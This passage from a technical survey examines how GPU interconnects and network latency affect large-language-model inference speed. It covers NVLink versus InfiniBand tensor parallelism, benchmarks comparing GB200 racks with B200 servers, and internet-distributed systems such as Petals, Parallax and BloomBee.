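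Chiu then changed only the software. CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of GPU operations so that the CPU can launch them together, cut the fixed delay to 13.7 microseconds and the total per token to 2.2 milliseconds. Registering the memory buffers in advance raised bandwidth for 16-megabyte messages by 33 percent but left the fixed delay at about 23 microseconds. Registration could therefore speed up prefill but would do little for decode.

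### Waiting for the slowest GPU

Profilers record some waiting time as communication. Devraj and colleagues at Cornell University analyzed about 293,000 exchanges from four models running on A100s, H100s and H200s. They found that GPUs in an eight-GPU domain can spend nearly 40 percent of their tensor-parallel communication time waiting for the slowest GPU.

The GPUs' clocks were not synchronized, so the team could not compare arrival times directly. Instead, it used the time each GPU spent in an exchange. An exchange ends on all GPUs at nearly the same moment, so the GPU that spends the least time in it must have arrived last. The extra time each other GPU spends in the exchange is how long it waited for the last one.

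The GPUs had equal work, and the slowest one changed from one exchange to the next, so a single faulty chip cannot explain the waits. Differences in matrix multiplication speed accounted for 78 percent of the gap in arrival times. Fixing all GPUs at the same clock frequency shortened the waits but did not remove them, and it slowed training by up to 14 percent.

These measurements come from fine-tuning on at most eight GPUs. The team extrapolated to 72 GPUs with a statistical model in which the expected wait grows with the logarithm of the number of GPUs. The model predicted the variation in computing time well in a run on 128 A100s, but the team did not measure waits in a domain of that size. To keep communication below 12 percent of a training step in the team's simulation, a 72-GPU domain needed 3.3 times as much bandwidth per GPU as a model that ignores waits would predict.

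The 40 percent figure may not apply to decode. In the fine-tuning runs, GPUs reached each exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart, after long matrix multiplications on thousands of tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model decoding on eight H100s reads weights for only about 33 microseconds between exchanges. Waits of hundreds of microseconds would make decoding many times slower than it is in practice. Prefill is closer to training because its matrix multiplications are also large.

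### Tensor parallelism across InfiniBand

In *LLM Inference Across NVLink and InfiniBand*, Zhang ran Qwen2.5-72B with 16-bit weights on two servers, each with eight H100s and eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand adapters. The test used one request at a time, with a 57-token prompt and a 512-token answer.

| Layout | GPUs | Speed per user | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, half a server | 4 | 60.8 tokens/s | 16.4 ms |
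| Tensor parallelism, one server | 8 | 99.5 tokens/s | 10.1 ms |
| Tensor parallelism in each server, pipeline between them | 16 | 67.5 tokens/s | 14.8 ms |
| Tensor parallelism across both servers | 16 | 34.3 tokens/s | 29.2 ms |

Extending tensor parallelism to the second server made the model almost three times slower, but Erdil's formula predicts a small speedup for a model of this size.

The pipeline result suggests that InfiniBand itself causes only part of the slowdown. Each token took 4.8 milliseconds longer, but moving the hidden state between servers adds only about 7 microseconds per transfer. Zhang attributes the pipeline's lower speed mainly to half of the GPUs being idle at any moment, although two half-length stages should take about as long as one server running all the layers.

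Some of this probably comes from the software that coordinates the servers. It did not support a feature that lets the CPU prepare the next step while the GPUs are still working, so vLLM turned that feature off in the 16-way test. Subtracting 4.8 milliseconds from the 16-way result would still leave 24.4 milliseconds per token, or 41 tokens per second. After allowing for faster reading, each all-reduce would take roughly 100 microseconds longer than within one server. The network's latency is only a few microseconds, so the communication software was probably slow too.

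Singhania and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing the all-reduce software and keeping the network. They found that between servers, NCCL was up to twice as slow as MPI, another library, for messages of 512 kibibytes to 1 mebibyte. In their method, the GPUs within each server first add up their results, and each GPU keeps one part of the sum. Servers then exchange these parts in pairs, changing partners after each step, so four servers need two steps and eight need three. Finally, the GPUs within each server share the finished parts.

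For messages of a few hundred kibibytes to 2 mebibytes, the method was up to 1.9 times faster than NCCL on one type of network and up to 3.6 times faster on InfiniBand. Llama 3.1 405B ran up to 1.72 times faster with it when answers were long.

The tests also show why a pipeline between servers can be slower than tensor parallelism. The pipeline was faster throughout with 32 long prompts and short answers, but tensor parallelism was faster with long answers, despite its slower exchanges. A pipeline has to divide the batch to keep both stages busy, but halving the batch from 32 to 16 requests cut the time of a typical matrix multiplication only from 0.61 to 0.57 milliseconds. Splitting the matrix in half, as tensor parallelism does, cut the time to 0.36 milliseconds because each GPU had fewer weights to read.

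### Macs and mixed clusters

Desktop clusters often use more ordinary connections, and RDMA has recently become available for some of them. Apple's *TN3205 low latency communication with RDMA over Thunderbolt* describes how to use it between Macs, with lower latency and less CPU work than ordinary network traffic over the same cables. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested it on four Mac Studios lent by Apple. According to Geerling, RDMA reduces latency from 300 to less than 50 microseconds.

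The four Macs ran Qwen3 235B at 32 tokens per second with RDMA and the program Exo, and each added Mac increased the speed. Llama.cpp, a program that does not support RDMA, slowed down as Macs were added. It ran at 20.4 tokens per second on a single Mac, according to AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost*.

The two setups differ in more than their connection. Llama.cpp gives each machine a consecutive block of layers, which would not speed up a single request even on a perfect network. Exo's speedup with more machines suggests that it used tensor parallelism, so it is unclear how much RDMA contributed.

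Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* gives a more direct comparison for Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters. It reports 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and 25 with RDMA, a difference of 160 milliseconds per token. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Kimi K2 has 61 layers with two all-reduces each, or 122 per token, and each all-reduce takes six steps in a ring of four Macs. Saving 250 microseconds per step would therefore save about 180 milliseconds per token.

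Geerling got about 30 tokens per second from the related model Kimi K2 Thinking, which needs more than 600 gigabytes and does not fit on one Mac. That speed is comfortable for one user. But the software was a prerelease version, and its problems repeatedly forced Geerling to restart the whole cluster.

A cluster can also work well without a fast link if its machines exchange data only once per request. In *Import AI 432*, Clark describes a test by Exo's developers that used a DGX Spark for prefill and a Mac Studio for decode. The Spark can do about four times as much arithmetic per second, while the Mac has three times the memory bandwidth. On Llama-3.1-8B, with an 8,192-token prompt and a 32-token answer, the pair was 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the Spark alone. Longer answers would reduce the advantage over the Mac, because the Spark speeds up only prefill.

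According to Willison, the KV cache traveled over 10-gigabit Ethernet. For this prompt, the cache is about 1.1 gigabytes and takes about 0.86 seconds to send. Prefill took 1.47 seconds, and the Spark sent each layer's cache while computing the following layers, so most of the transfer added no waiting time. Ordinary tensor parallelism cannot overlap its exchanges with computation this way.

### Faster, overlapped and smaller exchanges

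Software can reduce the time tensor parallelism loses to communication by making each exchange faster, overlapping it with computation or sending less data. Making exchanges faster is the simplest option because it leaves the model's results essentially unchanged. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) tested low-latency all-reduce routines on a GB200 NVL72 rack, with eight requests at a time and contexts of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. All the models tested ran faster, both on four GPUs in one server and on eight GPUs across two servers.

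Small batches leave little computation to overlap with the exchanges, but changing the model's architecture can allow more overlap. *Ladder-Residual* (2025) lets each block compute while the previous block's all-reduce is still running. The block's input therefore lacks the previous block's result, which enters the hidden state one block later.

This changes the model's output, so an existing model needs retraining. *Ladder-Residual* reports nearly 30 percent higher speed for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch with this design, performed about as well as standard ones. Converting part of Llama-3.1-8B required retraining on 3 billion tokens and caused little loss of accuracy. The accuracy tests used much smaller models than the speed test, so they do not show how accurate a converted 70-billion-parameter model would be.

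Compression sends the partial results with fewer bits per number. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* reports that all-reduces took up to 49 percent of prefill time on eight GPUs with 8-bit weights, even with switches doing the addition. Halving that time without adding overhead would shorten prefill by up to about a quarter. EQuARX, a method for Google's TPUs, came fairly close to that in results its developers reported in 2025. Its 8-bit all-reduces were 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit ones and made prefill 1.25 times as fast for Gemma 3 27B, or 20 percent less time, with little or no loss of quality.

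Compression saves much less time in decode when the batch is small. Halving an 8-kibibyte message saves about 0.01 microseconds of transfer at NVLink speed and about 0.1 microseconds at 50 GB/s, but compressing and restoring the numbers adds work to every exchange. Even at 1 gigabit per second, it would save only about 33 microseconds, far less than the tens of milliseconds of an internet round trip.

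## Benchmarks of racks and servers under realistic load

Companies that serve large models choose between whole systems rather than individual links. Benchmarks of these systems use larger models than most of the controlled experiments did, and up to thousands of simultaneous requests. But the systems differ in many ways besides their links, so it is harder to tell what the links contribute.

Most of the public results come from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra of the research firm SemiAnalysis report in *AgentX* (2026) that the firm runs the benchmark continuously on more than 1,000 chips.

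### Throughput against speed

InferenceX plots throughput per GPU against speed per user. Each point is one recipe at one number of simultaneous requests. The recipe sets how many GPUs do prefill, how many do decode and how widely the experts are spread. Larger batches raise throughput but make each user wait longer for every token. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) gives an example in which raising speed per user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cuts throughput per GPU about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

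A system's curve connects the points that no other recipe for that system beats on both measures. Two curves can be compared at the same speed per user, to see how many more tokens one system produces per GPU, or at the same throughput, to see how much faster one system answers. The throughput gap can look very large where the curves fall steeply. If a 10 percent increase in speed halves throughput, a system that is only 10 percent faster at every batch size will appear to produce twice as many tokens per GPU.

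The curve doesn't show the wait for the first token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes two rack recipes that differed much more in that wait than in token speed. InferenceX also counts prompt tokens in its throughput, so when prompts and answers are equally long, about half of the counted tokens are output.

Someone processing documents overnight cares about the slow, cheap end of the curve, while other customers pay extra for speed. According to *MeshRT* (2026), Anthropic sells a fast mode of Claude Opus that runs at about 2.5 times the default speed, and OpenAI is previewing a tier that serves GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second.

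### DeepSeek R1 on a rack and on servers

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares a 72-GPU rack with eight-GPU servers that use the same generation of chip. Both systems ran DeepSeek R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, on May 22, 2026. The tests used 4-bit weights, the model's built-in speculative decoding, and prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each. Both systems used Nvidia's serving software and ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs.

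A server's GPUs reach other servers over 400-gigabit Ethernet, at 50 GB/s each, compared with 900 GB/s over NVLink.

| Speed per user (tokens/s) | Rack, tokens/s per GPU | Servers, tokens/s per GPU | Rack ÷ servers | Rack, cost per million tokens | Servers, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | $0.044 | $0.044 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 | $0.066 | $0.078 |
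| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 | $0.091 | $0.178 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | $0.149 | $0.576 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 | $0.32 | $0.93 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.93 | $0.74 | $1.26 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 | $1.42 | $1.63 |
| 225 | 262 | 241 | 1.09 | $2.35 | $2.25 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | $3.30 | $2.81 |

The costs are based on $2.21 per GPU-hour for the rack and $1.95 for the servers, so a rack GPU has to produce 13 percent more tokens than a server GPU to break even. At 25 tokens per second per user, it barely does. At 125, the servers' tokens cost 3.87 times as much as the rack's, but from 225 upward the servers are cheaper. Only the servers could reach 300 tokens per second per user.

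### Why the gap is widest in the middle

The recipes account for most of this shape. Both systems put the experts on groups of four GPUs at the slow end, around 20 tokens per second per user, and on groups of eight at the fast end, above 200. The rack used much wider groups only between those ends. At its measured points of 91 and 164 tokens per second per user, it spread the experts over 32 GPUs, while the servers never used groups larger than eight.

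In a larger group of GPUs, each one has fewer weights to read. At four bits per weight, DeepSeek R1's experts take up about 330 gigabytes. In a group of eight, each GPU holds 41 gigabytes and needs 5.1 milliseconds to read them at 8 terabytes per second. In a group of 32, each holds 10 gigabytes and needs 1.3 milliseconds. If speculative decoding yields 1.8 tokens per pass, in line with the speedup DeepSeek reported, the larger group should save about 2.1 milliseconds per token.

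Both systems were tested with 180 simultaneous requests. The rack took 6.08 milliseconds per token with 36 GPUs, and the servers took 7.91 with 44, a difference of 1.8 milliseconds. Most of that difference is about what one would expect from reading fewer weights, as long as the exchanges among 32 GPUs stay fast enough not to cancel the gain.

This saving matters less at the ends of the curve. In the slowest recipe, each of the rack's decode GPUs handled about 800 requests, so arithmetic and caches took up much more of the time than expert weights did. In the fastest recipe, the whole rack handled four requests, so most experts were unused in a given pass and the GPUs had few expert weights to read, however wide the group was.

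SemiAnalysis explains the middle of the curve slightly differently, saying that decode becomes limited by the network. On NVLink, the expert exchanges can overlap with computation, but over Ethernet each would take up to 18 times as long, too long to fit within the computation time. This is a good reason not to spread a group over several servers, and none of the server recipes did. The benchmark therefore measured the penalty for avoiding the slow network rather than for using it.

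Wide expert parallelism across servers is workable at lower speeds per user. llm-d, an open-source serving project, used it to run GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, on 64 H200s, whose NVLink domains normally hold eight GPUs. On recorded coding sessions, users got about 37 to 41 tokens per second, at a cost of $3.55 per million output tokens. On the DeepSeek R1 curve, the rack leads by only about 15 percent at that speed.

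### How firm the 4.39 is

The rack's throughput at 125 tokens per second per user is interpolated from measurements of 7,698 tokens per second per GPU at 91 and 1,149 at 164. A straight line between them would give about 4,660 at 125, and a constant percentage decline would give about 3,190. The rack's advantage over the servers is therefore 3.4 to 5 times, depending on the method. The servers' figure is more certain because they were measured at 126 tokens per second per user.

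The same gap looks modest when the systems are compared at equal throughput per GPU. At 941 tokens per second per GPU, the servers deliver 125 tokens per second to each user and the rack delivers about 170, a little over a third more. This is probably the fairer way to describe how much the wider NVLink domain helped this model.

The servers might also have done better with other recipes. At 102 tokens per second per user, their best recipe used four GPUs for prefill and 40 for decode. If half of all tokens were prompt tokens, each prefill GPU processed about 15,600 of them per second, close to the highest rate in any server recipe tested, about 17,800. Faster expert exchanges could have added little at that speed per user, but more prefill GPUs might have helped. The servers used 12 prefill GPUs only in recipes with much lower speeds per user. At 125 tokens per second per user, prefill was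 not close to this limit.

### Kimi K2.5

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports peak throughput of 12,587 tokens per second per GPU for the rack and 4,021 for the servers, a ratio of 3.13, though this result has weaker support than the first comparison. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters and 384 experts per layer. Prompts had 8,192 tokens and answers had 1,024. Neither system used speculative decoding.

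The rack reached its peak throughput with decode groups of eight GPUs, and a group that size would also fit in one B200 server. The servers ran with groups of four and did prefill and decode on the same GPUs. Their tests stopped at 64 simultaneous requests, even though the last doubling had still raised throughput by 29 percent. The rack peaked at 2,048 requests. A server setup with prefill on separate GPUs, decode groups of eight and many more requests might have closed much of the gap.

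At the intermediate points, the rack was only about 14 percent ahead of the servers at the same speed per user when it also used groups of four. With 512 requests and groups of 16, it was about 2.3 times ahead, at 49 tokens per second per user. Wider groups probably contributed to the larger lead, but the number of requests also changed.

### Changing only the group width

*FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of wide groups because it used one rack and kept the GPUs, links and software the same. The team worked at the University of California, San Diego, on a GB200 NVL72 to which Nvidia gave them access. They wanted a strong baseline for a different design, so they ran vLLM with expert groups of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs. The table gives decode throughput in output tokens per second per GPU for prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

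| Model | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 32 GPUs | 64 GPUs | Best width compared with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, 229 billion parameters | 1,563 | 1,942 | 2,251 | 2,317 | 2,029 | +19% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 1,859 | 2,173 | 2,389 | 2,310 | 2,073 | +10% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 2,382 | 4,188 | 5,037 | 5,095 | 4,895 | +22% |

Across all three models and three prompt lengths, the best group size beat groups of four by 22 to 114 percent. But an ordinary server can already hold a group of eight, and the best size beat groups of eight by only about 6 to 23 percent. This is close to the rack's 15 percent lead on DeepSeek R1 at 25 tokens per second per user.

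The best width was always 16 or 32 GPUs, never 64. Each widening of the group frees memory for KV caches, but less than the one before. Qwen3's experts take about 57 gigabytes per GPU in a group of four, 28 in a group of eight and 7 in a group of 32. Going from 32 to 64 frees less than 4 more gigabytes per GPU and doubles the number of GPUs in every exchange.

The best width shrank further with simulated speculative decoding. Of the six workloads Fu and colleagues tested this way, four did best at a width of 16 and two at a width of 8. For those two, a domain of 72 GPUs gave vLLM no advantage in decode over a domain of eight, at least at the widths tested.

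All of these tests filled each GPU's memory with requests, so they cover only the slow, high-throughput end of the curve. The models tested were also small enough to fit on four GPUs. Quilici and colleagues note that a larger model, Kimi K3, does not fit even on one B200 server, so an operator without a rack has to split it across servers.

The design Fu and colleagues tested depends more directly on fast links. It puts attention and experts on separate GPUs, so the hidden states make a round trip between the two groups in every layer. To keep both groups busy, the engine splits each batch in two, and one half goes through attention while the experts process the other. Two halves are enough to hide the round trip on NVL72, but slower networks need three or more parts. In the team's tests on the rack, using three or four parts made each step slower because the GPUs repeated some work for every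 part. Even on NVLink, the design ranged from 1 percent slower to 17 percent faster than vLLM at its best width.

### The same job placed inside or across racks

Nvidia came across a fairly direct comparison of NVLink and InfiniBand while training its own model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the system scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights based on the scores. Nvidia ran this stage on GB200 racks, sometimes with more than 3,000 GPUs.

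*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the software assigning work to GPUs had no information about which of them shared a rack. It could therefore split an expert group across two or more racks, and the group's exchanges then went over InfiniBand. The team added a script that reads each GPU's NVLink domain at startup, and used the result to keep every group inside one rack. End-to-end throughput rose by 20 percent.

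The GPUs and the model stayed the same, so better placement probably caused the 20 percent gain in throughput, which means the job took about 17 percent less time. The exchanges must have sped up by more than that, because the job also includes arithmetic, scoring and running tools. The report does not give the share of groups that had crossed between racks. The 20 percent figure covers training as well as generation, so it cannot be applied to a service that only answers users.

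### What else differs between the systems

Besides having larger NVLink domains than B200 servers, GB200 racks use Nvidia's own Grace processors to run the serving software and prepare work for the GPUs, while B200 servers generally use Intel or AMD processors. How the processors are set up can also affect performance. In the same reinforcement learning job, Nvidia gained another 10 percent just by running each process on the processor socket nearest to its GPU.

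Memory can matter more than the links. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two racks with the same links, number of GPUs and memory bandwidth. The GB300 has 1.5 times the memory capacity and 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens per GPU, at 27 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis attributes this to a configuration with larger prefill batches and a wide decode pool, which did not fit in the GB200's memory.

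The choice of baseline has a similar effect. The design from San Diego was 1.3 to 2.36 times as fast as vLLM with groups of four, but most of that advantage disappeared when vLLM ran at its best width. InferenceX compares the best recipes submitted for each system, but nobody has searched all the possibilities. Nvidia engineers supplied the DeepSeek R1 recipes for both the rack and the servers. That probably made both curves better than an ordinary customer would get, though not necessarily by the same amount.

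Results from a newer test show how unstable such comparisons can be. AgentX, which SemiAnalysis released in August 2026, replays recorded sessions of coding agents. Quilici and colleagues report a median prompt of 88,000 tokens and a median answer of 413 tokens in the DeepSeek runs. Most of each prompt repeats earlier turns, so the system can read it from cache instead of recomputing it, which is why the token counts are so high. The table combines the GB200 figures from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB200 NVL72* (2026) with its GB300 figures.

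| Rack | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Rack, tokens/s per GPU | B200 server, tokens/s per GPU | Rack ÷ server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 110 | 30,489 | 34,892 | 0.87 |
| GB200 | 169 | 13,108 | 7,269 | 1.80 |
| GB200 | 227 | 4,252 | 3,932 | 1.08 |
| GB300 | 96 | 103,380 | 42,233 | 2.45 |
| GB300 | 159 | 6,914 | 7,947 | 0.87 |
| GB300 | 222 | 4,588 | 3,997 | 1.15 |

At around 160 to 170 tokens per second per user, the older rack was 80 percent ahead of the server and the newer one was 13 percent behind it. The two racks have identical links, so the links cannot explain the difference between them. At that speed, the older rack was handling about 43 requests and the newer one about four, which suggests that nobody had yet submitted a good recipe for the newer rack.

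Servers outperform racks on some models. In SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for GLM-5*, which ranks systems at 50 tokens per second per user, B300 and B200 servers produced 2,988 and 2,792 tokens per second per GPU, while the GB200 and GB300 racks produced 1,553 and 1,482. Both servers also beat both racks in throughput per dollar on MiniMax M3, a 432-billion-parameter model. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* attributes this to the program that routes requests and the lack of well-tuned code for wide expert parallelism, and says the explanation is "not about the fabric".

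Software can distort results in the racks' favor too. Kimi K3 has to run across several B200 servers, and until shortly before the August results, vLLM could not combine pipeline parallelism with speculative decoding. The servers' poor results on that model were therefore partly due to a missing software feature. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* makes a similar point about Nvidia's older Hopper chips, for which nobody had written the code that Kimi K3 needs.

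### Vera Rubin and TPUs

The industry group MLCommons published the first results from its MLPerf Endpoints benchmark in November 2026, including some for Kimi K3 on agent workloads. Nvidia (2026) reports that its newest rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, delivered more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt of GB300 NVL72, with each user getting at least 50 tokens per second. The Vera Rubin results were still provisional.

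| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 |

Both racks have 72-GPU domains, but neither test used all 72 GPUs, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of domain size. Each Vera Rubin GPU has twice the link bandwidth of a GB300 GPU but produced 28 times as many tokens. Faster memory and arithmetic must explain part of that gap, and so must the difference in load, since the GB300 was handling only one request per GPU.

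*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports an even larger ratio for DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX. Nvidia made these measurements itself and published them before SemiAnalysis had reviewed them. Koparkar attributes the gains to at least half a dozen techniques, including better routing and caching, but does not separate their effects.

No published benchmark of TPU serving isolates the effect of the links. InferenceX is the most likely source of a direct comparison with Nvidia's racks, but in August 2026 Quilici and colleagues still listed TPU results as coming later in the year. Google reports up to 50 percent better latency from the TPU 8i network, but doesn't support that figure with a serving test in which only the network changes. The case for large, fast domains on TPUs therefore still rests mainly on calculations and on Google's older tests with PaLM.

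### TileRT and the fastest single answers

The highest speed per user in this group of GPU benchmarks came from a single eight-GPU B200 server running TileRT, a program for decoding one request as quickly as possible. It ran a 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 model with 8-bit weights at 494 tokens per second for prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens, and at 340 with 8,000-token prompts. The best results from conventional software were 256 and 181 tokens per second, respectively, even though those used 4-bit weights, which take half as long to read. Shan and colleagues report that the 181 result came from a GB300 rack.

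Conventional serving software runs each pass as thousands of small GPU programs, and the GPU spends time starting and finishing each one. Intermediate results often go to main memory and back between programs. TileRT compiles the whole decode process into one program that stays on the GPUs. The GPUs can then load weights, compute and exchange data at the same time, in small pieces. In the attention layers, one GPU selects which earlier tokens to use while the other seven do the rest of the work.

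This speed comes with lower throughput per GPU. TileRT handles one request at a time per server, and with 8,000-token prompts it processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, counting prompt tokens. The GB300 rack processed about 240 while giving each of 12 users 154 tokens per second. TileRT also needs substantial new engineering for each model design. Even so, Xiaomi and Z.ai, the developer of GLM, already use it for premium high-speed services.

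TileRT's results suggest that the fastest answers don't need a 72-GPU domain. With one request, the GPUs read only about 42 gigabytes of weights per token at 8 bits. A server's eight GPUs can read that much in 0.66 milliseconds, so spreading the work over more GPUs could save only a fraction of a millisecond. Much of the rest of the 2 milliseconds per token is delay, and TileRT shows that software can remove a good part of it.

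The eight GPUs still need very fast links to each other. If GLM-5 has 78 layers, as GLM-5.2 does, and each layer needs two exchanges, a pass contains 156 exchanges. At 494 tokens per second, and assuming that speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, a pass takes about 6 milliseconds, or 39 microseconds per exchange, including the reading and arithmetic in between. By Erdil's formula, an exchange among eight GPUs in separate servers would take about 37 microseconds by itself.

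## Systems that run models over the internet

Machines on the internet are often tens of milliseconds apart, so the systems that join them rely on pipeline parallelism, which needs the fewest transfers. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) calculates the resulting speed limit for a single request. If two machines each hold half of a model, every token requires two trips between them. When each trip takes 100 milliseconds, the pipeline cannot exceed 5 tokens per second, however fast the GPUs are.

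### Petals

*Petals* (2022) introduced the first widely used system of this kind, also called Petals. Volunteers contribute GPUs that jointly hold a model, and anyone can connect and use it. In *Petals*, Willison compares the system to the file-sharing network BitTorrent because each participant runs only part of the model. Willison tried it in January 2023 with BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and had to download only 8 of its 352 gigabytes.

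*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the system's developers, describes the full design, which divides the work between clients and servers. A client is the user's machine and holds only the parts of the model that turn tokens into hidden states and back, less than 3 percent of BLOOM's weights. Each server is a pipeline stage that keeps the KV cache for its own layers and passes on hidden states at 8 bits per number. The client measures its delay to each server and picks the chain of servers that should take the least time.

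Volunteers can switch off their machines at any moment, and when a server disappears, its part of the KV cache is lost. The Petals client therefore keeps a copy of every hidden state it has sent to each stage. When a server fails, the client finds another one with the same layers and sends it the stored hidden states, which the new server uses to rebuild the cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a small version of BLOOM and 1,024-token sequences, making one in every thousand transfers fail. Petals ran at 7.76 tokens per second, while a system that started over after each failure ran at 0.48. Without failures, the system that started over was faster, at 15.5 tokens per second compared with 10.7 for Petals.

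The table gives speeds for a single user and sequences of 128 tokens. The connections were simulated except in the first and last rows.

| Model | Machines | Connection, round-trip time | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | 3 A100s in one server | NVLink | 2.46 |
| BLOOM-176B | 3 A100s | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| BLOOM-176B | 3 A100s | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| BLOOM-176B | 3 A100s | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.23 |
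| Llama 2 70B | 3 T4s | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 T4s | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.57 |
| BLOOM-176B | 12 virtual servers | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.24 |
| BLOOM-176B | 12 virtual servers | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 0.57 |
| BLOOM-176B | 14 servers in Europe and North America | Internet, 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s | 0.83 |

Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth made almost no difference, but the longer round trip raised the time per token for Llama 2 70B from 437 to 637 milliseconds. The extra 200 milliseconds matches four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds each, from the client through three servers and back. With 12 servers, which require more trips, the same longer round trip added 950 milliseconds per token.

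Distance only halved BLOOM's speed compared with NVLink, partly because everything else was slow. The NVLink server took 407 milliseconds per token, although three A100s working one after the other need only about 88 milliseconds to read 176 gigabytes of weights. If a server came close to 88 milliseconds, adding 200 milliseconds of travel time would cut its speed by more than a factor of three. Distance therefore reduces speed by a larger proportion as chips and software get faster.

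Petals was meant for people who could otherwise run such a model only by offloading, in which a single GPU copies the weights from the computer's main memory for every token. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that offloading could generate at most 0.18 tokens per second with BLOOM, less than a quarter of the speed of the 14 scattered servers.

### Choosing machines and routes

Later systems tried to use the same kind of hardware better. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, criticize Petals for assigning layers and requests by simple local rules, which can leave fast GPUs waiting for slow ones. Parallax plans the whole pool in two steps. The planner first decides which layers go where. It keeps each replica within one region and gives it as few stages as possible, because each extra stage adds a network hop. It scores a plan with *k* replicas as

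*k*^α / (computing time + stages per replica × time per hop)

where α sets how much extra replicas count compared with the speed of each one. For every request, a second step then finds the fastest path through the layers. The path can cross from one replica to another, so a request might run its early layers on a machine in one replica and its later layers on a less busy machine in another. The GPUs publish their current speeds and delays every one or two seconds to keep these choices up to date.

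In a test, Parallax ran Qwen3-32B on five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s in different data centers, about 10 milliseconds apart over public networks. The model's 16-bit weights take up about 64 gigabytes, so with room for caches each replica needs at least three of these cards. Parallax completed on average 1.58 times as many requests per second as HexGen, an earlier system for mixed GPUs, and up to 3.6 times as many (0.40 versus 0.11).

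Tong and colleagues count requests instead of tokens, so their results are hard to compare with others. They also report average response times such as 37.6 milliseconds, which is too short for a full answer when every token has to cross several 10-millisecond links, so the unit is probably seconds. Their comparison with HexGen would still hold, but it mainly shows the benefit of better planning rather than how much the network slows inference.

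### The same model in one data center and in three states

Chen and colleagues, who built a system called BloomBee on top of Petals, measured how much of Petals' running time goes to communication. They split LLaMA-30B evenly over three RTX 5090s and processed 32 requests at a time. Communication took 17.8 percent of the time in a data center with 45-gigabit Ethernet, and 56.6 percent when the machines were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, connected by links that carried 331 and 76.5 Mbit/s.

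Each stage sent 416 kilobytes per pass in both cases, but the transfer time rose from 10 to 58 milliseconds. Copying data between the GPU, the CPU and the network adapter took only about 3 milliseconds, so speeding that up would have helped little. At the data center's 45 Gbit/s, 416 kilobytes should take less than 0.1 milliseconds, so nearly all of the 10 milliseconds came from software and other fixed delays. A well-tuned data-center system would spend much less than 17.8 percent of its time on transfers, and the true penalty for leaving the data center is therefore larger than the two percentages suggest.

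BloomBee reduces communication in several ways:

- It moves KV caches to the CPU's memory when that frees enough GPU memory to put more layers on each machine. The pipeline then needs fewer machines and fewer hops.
- It divides the batch into smaller groups, so that a GPU can work on one group while the previous group's hidden states cross the network.
- It compresses hidden states without changing any values. Each 16-bit number consists of two bytes, and the first byte follows much more regular patterns than the second. BloomBee stores all the first bytes together, which lets an ordinary compression program find more repetition.

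A planner picks the combination with the highest predicted throughput. Moving caches to the CPU let two GPUs do the work of three. At 20 Mbit/s, the two GPUs were 22 percent faster than the three because they had one fewer hop, and they produced 1.82 times as many tokens per dollar.

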